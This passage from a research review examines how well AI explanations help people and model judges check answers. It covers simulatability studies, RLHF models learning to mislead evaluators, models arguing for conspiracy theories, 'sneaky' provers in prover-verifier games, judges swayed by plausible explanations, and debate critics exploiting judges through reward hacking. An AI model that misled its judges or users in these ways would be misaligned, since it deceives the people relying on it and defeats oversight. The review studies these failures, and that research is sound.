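Chen, Brahman and colleagues wanted an explanation that merely restates the answer to score about zero. Their baseline B is therefore a "vacuous" explanation that combines the question and the answer in one sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." When they scored vacuous sentences as explanations, the sentences got low scores on their measure but quite high leakage-adjusted scores. But the baseline reveals the label, as *RORA* notes, and a reader who is already nearly certain of the label can gain little more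 information. Raising the label's probability from 0.95 to 1 adds only 0.07 bits.

The formula works for either the model's verdict or the gold label, but the two results can have opposite signs. Suppose a model calls a claim true, and its explanation raises a reader's probability for "true" from 0.6 to 0.9. The reader gains 0.585 bits about the verdict. If the claim is false, the reader also loses 2 bits about the truth, because the probability of the correct label has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1.

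If this happens with every explanation and the model is right 80% of the time, the average gain about the truth is 0.8 × 0.585 − 0.2 × 2, or about 0.07 bits. Below about 77% accuracy, the average gain is negative, even though each explanation still scores 0.585 bits for conveying the verdict. Chen, Brahman and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation for a wrong answer can get a positive score and say that their measure can't replace accuracy.

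### Language models as readers

Testing thousands of explanations on people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models as readers instead. The results depend heavily on the reading model's prior knowledge and on what the explanation reveals.

Deleting label words, as in LIAR-PLUS, doesn't solve the leakage problem. The classifier in *READER* could still recover the AI-text detector's verdicts from rationales with the words "AI" and "human" masked, because the remaining words were enough. For example, calling a text "polished" and "generic" obviously implies that a machine wrote it.

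Such a rationale is hard to check even though it is easy to understand. One of the texts was a scathing film review that included the phrase "you know?". READER cited the phrase as a sign of AI writing, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited it as a sign of human writing. The review was AI-written, but a person who saw only the two rationales would have had little basis for choosing between them.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares models' own written reasons for their answers with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected an answer. The attribution method changes pieces of a passage and records how the model's answer changes. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to one question about a passage and predicted the same model's answer to another question about it. The table shows how much each kind of explanation of the first answer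 helped, averaged over three small models and 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 points |
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 points |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.6 points |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.5 points |
| The influential text, rewritten by a model to be more fluent | 2.1 points |
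| The most influential words | −0.3 points |

Fluent wording clearly wasn't what helped, since the rewritten version did much worse than a fixed template with the sentence pasted in.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but its benefit was mostly unrelated to the model being explained. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2, so about three-quarters of the gain remained when the reasoning came from a different model. The reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5-mini understand the passage, and the other models often gave the same answers as Llama. In one example, GPT-5-mini first predicted a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, and the reasoning included this fact, which practically answered the question.

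When the task is easy for the reader, an explanation may have almost no effect. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to predict how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them. A reader who always gave the correct label would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time.

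On several datasets, readers correctly predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time from the class names alone, without any explanation or example of its behaviour. To do that, they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves. Readers and the classifier apparently had trouble with the same texts, so even predicting a model's errors doesn't show that a reader learned anything from an explanation.

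Explanations helped three of the four readers only slightly and did not help the fourth. What the explanations said often seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the label "dentist", while another listed "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence for it. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. On film reviews, the readers were asked to predict the classifier's label, but they gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever else they were shown.

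One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the reader has to use the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested this with a dummy explanation that only named the class, for instance by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Anonymous labels stopped readers from relying on what they already knew, but an explanation could then score well just by revealing what the labels stood for.

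Poché and colleagues say their results "do not establish that explanations are unused". The explanations may have contained little new information. They helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The readers were also small models that did not reason before answering.

Explanations do seem to help larger models predict a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five models, several of them also among the 18, read a model's answer to a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted its answer for a similar case. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which corrected between 11% and 37% of the mistakes they made without them. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models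 that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained some information about how that particular model decides.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five readers into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve despite that principle.

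Mayne and colleagues treat their measure as a test of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects how the model really decides. The measure doesn't test whether those decisions are correct. A model that diagnosed heart disease from a patient's sex alone, and said so, would be easy to predict but often wrong.

### Can model readers replace people?

The best direct comparison so far is discouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and models the same kind of task. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without and then with its explanation.

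| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| People's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Share of predictions on which people and the model judge agreed | 60.1% | 59.1% |

People became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their accuracy rose by two percentage points, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would run from about −3 to 7 points. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and models, but the evidence that they help people is weak.

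The model judges gained far more, about 31 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. The comparison isn't exact, because these averages cover explanations from three models, whereas people saw only GPT-4's. The model judges could also decline to predict. On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy before it saw the explanation was 40.5%, worse than guessing, which suggests that declining counted as a mistake. Part of the gain may therefore come from answering more often. Still, someone who had tested only the models would have expected explanations to be very useful to people.

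The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can mislead someone who was right without it. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the comparison as an example of a plausible detail that distracts people from the model's actual answer.

Using models in place of human readers can overestimate or underestimate how much explanations help people. A model that can already reach the answer unaided may gain nothing from an explanation that would help a person, while a model with less knowledge than a person may gain much more. Measures of agreement on the final labels, such as Cohen's kappa, don't show this difference. Researchers who want to replace human judges with models therefore need to test both models and people with and without explanations, and compare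 how much each group gains.

It may be easier to use models to compare kinds of explanation than to estimate how well people will do. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, replaced the participants in a study of two kinds of explanation with seven models, which reproduced most of the study's conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended the idea to five studies and 14 models and tested whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people did. The match varied with the model and the task, so a model that predicts people's preferences in one study may not do so in another.

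## What happens when a model is trained or told to convince?

A model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and the people judging it may not notice. In one experiment with ordinary training on human approval, nearly all the extra approval was for wrong answers. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training models against a weaker checker or an opponent. Both have worked to some extent in mathematics, but both have also produced models that are good at fooling their judge.

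### Two ways to win approval

Suppose a model earns a reward whenever a judge accepts its answer. If the model is right on a share c of questions, and the judge accepts a share H of the right answers and F of the wrong ones, then

approval = c × H + (1 − c) × F.

If a model is right half the time and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the judge approves 60% of its answers overall. The model could raise approval to 70% by getting 75% of questions right. It could also reach 70% by staying at 50% accuracy and making its wrong answers harder to fault, so that the judge accepts 60% of them. The reward is the same in both cases, but the judge is wrong 25% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. Only someone with the gold labels could tell which had happened.

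In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens under a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, without telling the models to mislead anyone. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

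In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the text, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues tried two sources of reward. One imitated the judgments people had made in Khan and colleagues' debate study, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The reward for this task was based on a few simple tests that stood in for human checking.

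| | Questions, debate-study reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

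The first two rows can also be used to estimate how the extra approval was split between wrong and right outputs. Accepting another wrong output raises the evaluators' error rate, while accepting another right one lowers it. If the models' accuracy had stayed the same, the increase in accepted wrong outputs, as a share of all outputs, would be half the sum of the changes in approval and error rate, and the increase in accepted right outputs would be half their difference. For programs, that gives 14.35 points more wrong outputs accepted and practically no change for right ones. For questions with the Chatbot Arena reward, the increases are 8.4 points for wrong answers and 1.0 for right ones. With the debate-study reward, evaluators accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer right ones. Evaluators therefore became worse at telling right from wrong as well as more willing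 to approve, and with the debate-study reward their judgments were less accurate than chance.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after the models were trained, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they didn't put in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

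These were small models from 2023, so the size of the effect may differ today. But the evaluators could also read the text or run the program, so someone with only the model's argument would have had less protection against being misled.

### Models told to mislead

Other researchers tell a model which side to take. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then gave its verdict, which was deceptive about half the time, and people could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

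Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than deceptive verdicts without explanations. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking or who trusted AI less weren't necessarily better protected.

Comparing deceptive explanations with honest ones needs some care because an honest explanation can't do much to strengthen the belief of someone who already thinks a false headline is false, while a deceptive one can change their mind. Danry and colleagues also selected fluent, relevant explanations, so the results show the effect of deceptive explanations at their best.

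People were less convinced by explanations that were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if everything in the explanation were true. One headline was about Newsmax, a conservative news channel, planning to expand to capitalise on support for Donald Trump and anger at Fox News. The explanation for calling it true was that Newsmax had vocally supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand.

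Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot such gaps. Readers can look for them without any sources, so this is one of the few checks available to someone who has only the explanation. But it doesn't detect invented facts. If the blowouts in the oil-spill explanation were made up, the argument would still be valid, but its premises would be false.

### What an instruction to be accurate changed

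Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, avoided the problem of unequal starting points by asking 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory in conversation, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

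| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

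Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was, on average, about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. When they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting them but stayed about as effective at debunking them.

Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still argued for the theory but raised belief by about 7.6 points instead of 11.9, or 64% of its earlier effect. The paper's discussion attributes the reduction largely to the first group, but these figures suggest that weaker persuasion in the second accounts for about half of it.

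GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without the instruction. It complied in 21.4% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average when it was supposed to rise. The other three models in that experiment complied at least 88% of the time. (Their prompt explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.)

False claims weren't necessary to mislead people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, compared with 5.1 points under the accuracy instruction. A model can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that would make them harmless. Checking every sentence of an explanation is therefore not enough, because the sentences can all be true while the conclusion is false. Claude Opus 4.6 also moved people further towards the theories than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4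 did, with about half as many false claims, though three models are too few to show a pattern.

People didn't seem to notice that they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.11 and 3.84 on a five-point scale. In a second conversation, they learned that the model had misled them and saw its false claims corrected. This lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. The result is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and from a source that had the facts, and a reader who has only the first explanation doesn't get that correction.

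### Training a model to be checkable

Instead of rewarding approval alone, researchers can train the judge to resist misleading answers while they train the model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. Their goal was a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts (completeness) and a verifier that no misleading solution can fool (soundness). Each round of training works like this:

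1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are *incorrect* and convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

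The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for solutions to the same problem. If the score is 0.8 above average, the prover gains 0.8 when the solution fits the prover's role and loses 0.8 when it doesn't. If the score is average or lower, the prover loses 1 point whether or not the solution fits. The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a convincing wrong answer, though it would if the reward depended on approval alone.

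In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. After training that rewarded only correct final answers, the prover's solutions were usually right but hard to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from before the training. When the prover was trained through the game instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, even though the model had become better at mathematics.

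However, the helpful prover's performance improved only half as much as that of a model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two models' accuracies at 60% and 80% respectively, which would mean that the original model got about 40% right.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues caution that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, the game makes a model easier to check in the helpful role but harder to check in the sneaky one, so someone reading a solution has to rely on the model being in the helpful role.

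The verifier's size also mattered. The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next. In both cases the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed this.

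The task was probably easier than it would be in most real uses, because the researchers needed the right answers to train the models and the problems were simple enough for a person to redo. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about claims that readers can check only against an outside source.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss in performance by splitting the prover in two. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrote its solution so that a verifier could check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, although they note that the prover in that version couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people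 could check the translations. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator was meant to keep those wrong answers too.

### Persuasive, true and faithful

Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" because it gives the same answer as the solver. The word usually means that an explanation reflects how the model really decides, which neither implies nor follows from the explanation being true or persuasive.

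A problem from OpenAI's summary illustrates the differences. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. So the father is 45.

- **Persuasive but not true.** In a later round of training, the sneaky prover calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication is correct, and a hurried reader might miss that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.
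- **True but not persuasive.** Suppose a model answers 45 with correct but tangled working. A reader who can't follow it in 45 seconds may reject the answer.
- **True but not faithful.** Suppose a model remembers the answer from its training data and then writes out the calculation. The steps prove that the father is 45, but the model didn't use them to get there.
- **Faithful but not true.** Suppose a model misreads the problem, really does multiply by five twice, and shows this working. The text could be identical to the sneaky prover's.
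- **Persuasive but not faithful.** Participants in the exam-problem experiment found the one-sided arguments helpful more often than DeepSeek R1's own text, although a different model wrote them.
- **Faithful but not persuasive.** If a model reaches 45 after several false starts and shows all of them, the reader may lose confidence in a correct answer.

A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't need a faithful explanation if they can check the steps. Whether a proof is sound doesn't depend on how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining how a model reasoned from making its solution easy to verify. Faithfulness matters more when readers can't check the steps and must decide whether to trust the model's method.

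### Plausible explanations and model judges

Model judges, which developers increasingly use in training, can have the same weakness as the people in the study by Wen and colleagues. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that read both text and images. The models judged whether the answer to a question about a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, was correct. The main test had 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. The researchers changed only the explanation given with each answer.

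| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

Total approval rose from about 67% to 78% when a plain justification was added, although no answer had improved. A model trained for this approval could gain a lot just by adding a plausible explanation.

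The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well (their d′ hardly changed), but they had lowered their cutoff for accepting an answer. Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A judge that had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when given one.

Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary justifications. But generic text that gave no reasons made judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter. Open-weight judges were affected most. Two of the commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without. Warning the judges or having them solve the question first gave limited protection that varied by model.

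### Training by debate

A critic might keep such a judge from being fooled during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model played two roles, solving the problem and criticising the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

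Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy first improved and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the task better. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which was only slightly higher than the 72.6% peak without one. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without a critic.

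The steadier accuracy is probably more useful than the two extra points. When nobody has the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered accuracy, which then fell quickly. Formatting alone evidently didn't make solutions easier for this judge to assess.

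The critic learned to exploit the judge too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains in a summary for general readers that in early trials with no limit on the length of the critic's arguments, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, it often accepted false objections. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped in that case.

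A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) at DeepMind had a more mixed result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The researchers think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Instructions had less influence here than in the conversations about conspiracy theories. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and tell the truth, but the critics earned more reward by objecting, and by late in training they rarely conceded. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions won more votes. An instruction to be accurate may therefore lose its effect if later training rewards something else.

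The researchers plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic once people use the model. They accept that the critic may lie, provided the solver becomes more accurate as a result. The debates are therefore not meant as explanations for users. No people judged the solutions either, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate training makes a model's answers easier for a person to check.

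In a separate test, the researchers trained critics with access to the right answers. A critic learned fairly well to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge may have tended to stick to its initial verdict.

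## What do judges gain from evidence they can check?

People judge an AI's verdict better when they can check it against something other than the AI's own argument, such as a source passage. In two experiments on fact-checking, evidence of this kind improved people's ability to tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, by about 10 points in one experiment and about 23 in the other. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence mostly made people side with the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

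### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Improvement here means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The paper's main example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way through and marks the path, a person can follow it much faster than they could find one. They can catch the AI's mistakes and only have to solve the mazes where it failed.

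Arithmetic works the same way. Suppose a model gives 83 × 97 = 8,051 as evidence that 8,051 is not prime. Someone looking for a factor would have to try 22 smaller primes before reaching 83, but a reader can check the model's answer with one multiplication, without consulting a source or trusting the model.

This check can show that a number isn't prime, but not that it is. If the model had written 81 × 97, the reader would see that the explanation is wrong, because the product is 7,857, but still wouldn't know whether 8,051 is prime. And if the model says that 8,053 *is* prime, the obvious way to check is to divide it by all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as solving the problem. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes, where one blocked path doesn't show that there is no other way through.

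When people can check answers perfectly, even a bad AI is useful. Let q be the AI's accuracy and a the person's accuracy alone. If the person accepts every right answer and solves the remaining problems unaided, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q) × a.

In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

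### When the text can't settle the question

The oil-spill claim is different. Fok and Weld borrow four conditions from the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos for when one person can demonstrate an answer to another:

1. They share a system of words or mathematics.
2. There is enough information to reach the answer within that system.
3. The person who can't solve the problem knows enough to recognise a correct solution.
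4. The person with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The multiplication meets all four conditions. The oil-spill explanation fails the second because it can't confirm its own facts, however well it is written. A quote from a reliable record of spills could confirm them, if the reader had reason to believe the quote was genuine. This is why verified quotes mattered so much in the debates about hidden stories.

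Evidence also has to bear on the whole question. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which an AI highlights part of a text. In one, the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, which settles where he was born. In the other, it highlights a film reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so the praise isn't enough to show that the review is positive.

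To support their theory, they sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the answer. In all five tests where the explanations did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score alone gave the same result.

Fok and Weld sorted the cases behind this pattern themselves, and some of their choices are debatable. They classed a test of logical reasoning with written reasons as "not verifiable". Yet in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students could check written reasons against the question, and their accuracy rose above the AI's. The theory would be easier to test if researchers decided which explanations were verifiable before seeing the results.

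Layout can matter too, even when the text contains everything the reader needs. Nguyen (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 people on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They did significantly better with interactive versions than with plain step-by-step text. They were also faster, taking 57.9 seconds with an interactive graph of the steps and 64.7 seconds with plain text.

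### Explanations help most with easy decisions

The third condition, that the reader knows enough to recognise a correct solution, is often the hardest to meet. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and use an AI's suggestion to help pick the profession of the person described from five options. About half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most.

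The analysis covers 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most common answer. Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people spread their answers evenly over the five professions.

On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlights chose the AI's wrong answer less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared or even reversed on the hardest biographies (p = .039 for the change with difficulty). Accuracy showed a similar pattern, but the change with difficulty was not significant (p = .118). Even on easy biographies, both groups chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people working without AI did.

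Zhang and colleagues think that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the AI's suggestion with. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that checking depends on prior knowledge. It also means that such explanations help least when people most need help. They could still help people supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut content moderation cases, which a person could make individually but not at that volume.

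### Passages against explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) directly compared explanations with source passages as aids for judging claims. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, so the accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but few later experiments separate explanations from passages so cleanly. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, trying to make them hard to judge.

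The study had five groups of 16 people. One saw only the claim. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs a search program could find. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same paragraphs, and a fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group saw two arguments by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it.

| What people saw | Right overall | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination | Minutes per claim |
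|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | 10 points | |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 33 points | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 22 points | 1.01 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 30 points | 2.7 |
| Arguments for and against | about 69% | 73% | 56% | 29 points | |

The two approximate figures are averages of the next two columns, weighted by how often ChatGPT's verdict was right (78% of the claims). Discrimination is measured against that verdict, even for people who hadn't seen it.

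People judged claims as accurately with explanations as with passages, and took 40% as long. But those who read a wrong explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points when it was wrong. Explanations therefore lead to higher overall accuracy only if the model is right more than 19 / (8 + 19), or about 70%, of the time. ChatGPT was above that level when it had the passages, but without them it was right only 59.5% of the time.

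The passages improved discrimination by 23 points over the claim alone, and the explanation improved it by 12. Still, someone who adopted ChatGPT's verdict every time would have scored 78%, slightly more than any of the five groups.

Each person saw only four or five wrong verdicts, so the figures for those verdicts are rough. The 19-point gap between passages and explanations has a 95% interval of about 2 to 36 points. The paper reports that people did significantly worse with a wrong explanation than with the claim alone, but the interval for that 14-point gap is about −3 to 31 points, which includes zero.

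Showing judges arguments for and against, instead of a single explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when it was right. Judges' discrimination was better with both arguments than with one explanation, and about the same as with one explanation plus the passages.

### How people caught the errors

Participants also wrote down how they had decided. When people with only an explanation correctly rejected it, their most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A careful reader can notice this contradiction without a source.

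When people also had the passages, 64% of their correct rejections relied on information in the passages, and only 16% on a contradiction. Passages can therefore expose errors that people can't detect from the explanation alone. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT ranked him third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it, with the same number of wins both times. A reader can see that the two arguments conflict, but needs a ranked list of managers to know which is right.

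The passages lacked some of the evidence needed to decide 18.5% of the claims, and people judged those claims less accurately. Adding the explanation to the passages didn't significantly improve accuracy, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong.

### Whether people look at the evidence

Evidence can help people check an answer only if they read it, and often they don't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied explanations and links to sources separately, using factual questions that most people had answered incorrectly without help. According to *Show me the evidence*, people accepted wrong answers less often when the AI listed sources, but they clicked on a link only 22% to 28% of the time. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the sources' names.

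*Show me the evidence* (January 2026) showed 208 participants an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents in the same window, and they chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

Explanations made people read less. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw different kinds. Yet decisions were about equally good in all three groups. Overall, people used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the gap between these rates was 37 to 39 points in every group. The explanations pointed to specific parts of the documents, which may have made them easier to check than those in Si and colleagues' study.

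Because every group could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved people's decisions. Choosing to do more research is also a weaker response than rejecting a verdict, since it doesn't require finding an error.

One of the claims shows what a whole document can add to a quote. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. It came from a meme that had cut a quotation short. According to one of the documents, the original said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Someone who saw only the first half would have had a genuine quote supporting a false claim.

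However, reading a document doesn't show whether it is reliable. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how trustworthy the texts were, sometimes based only on whether they contained statistics.

### Evidence without the verdict

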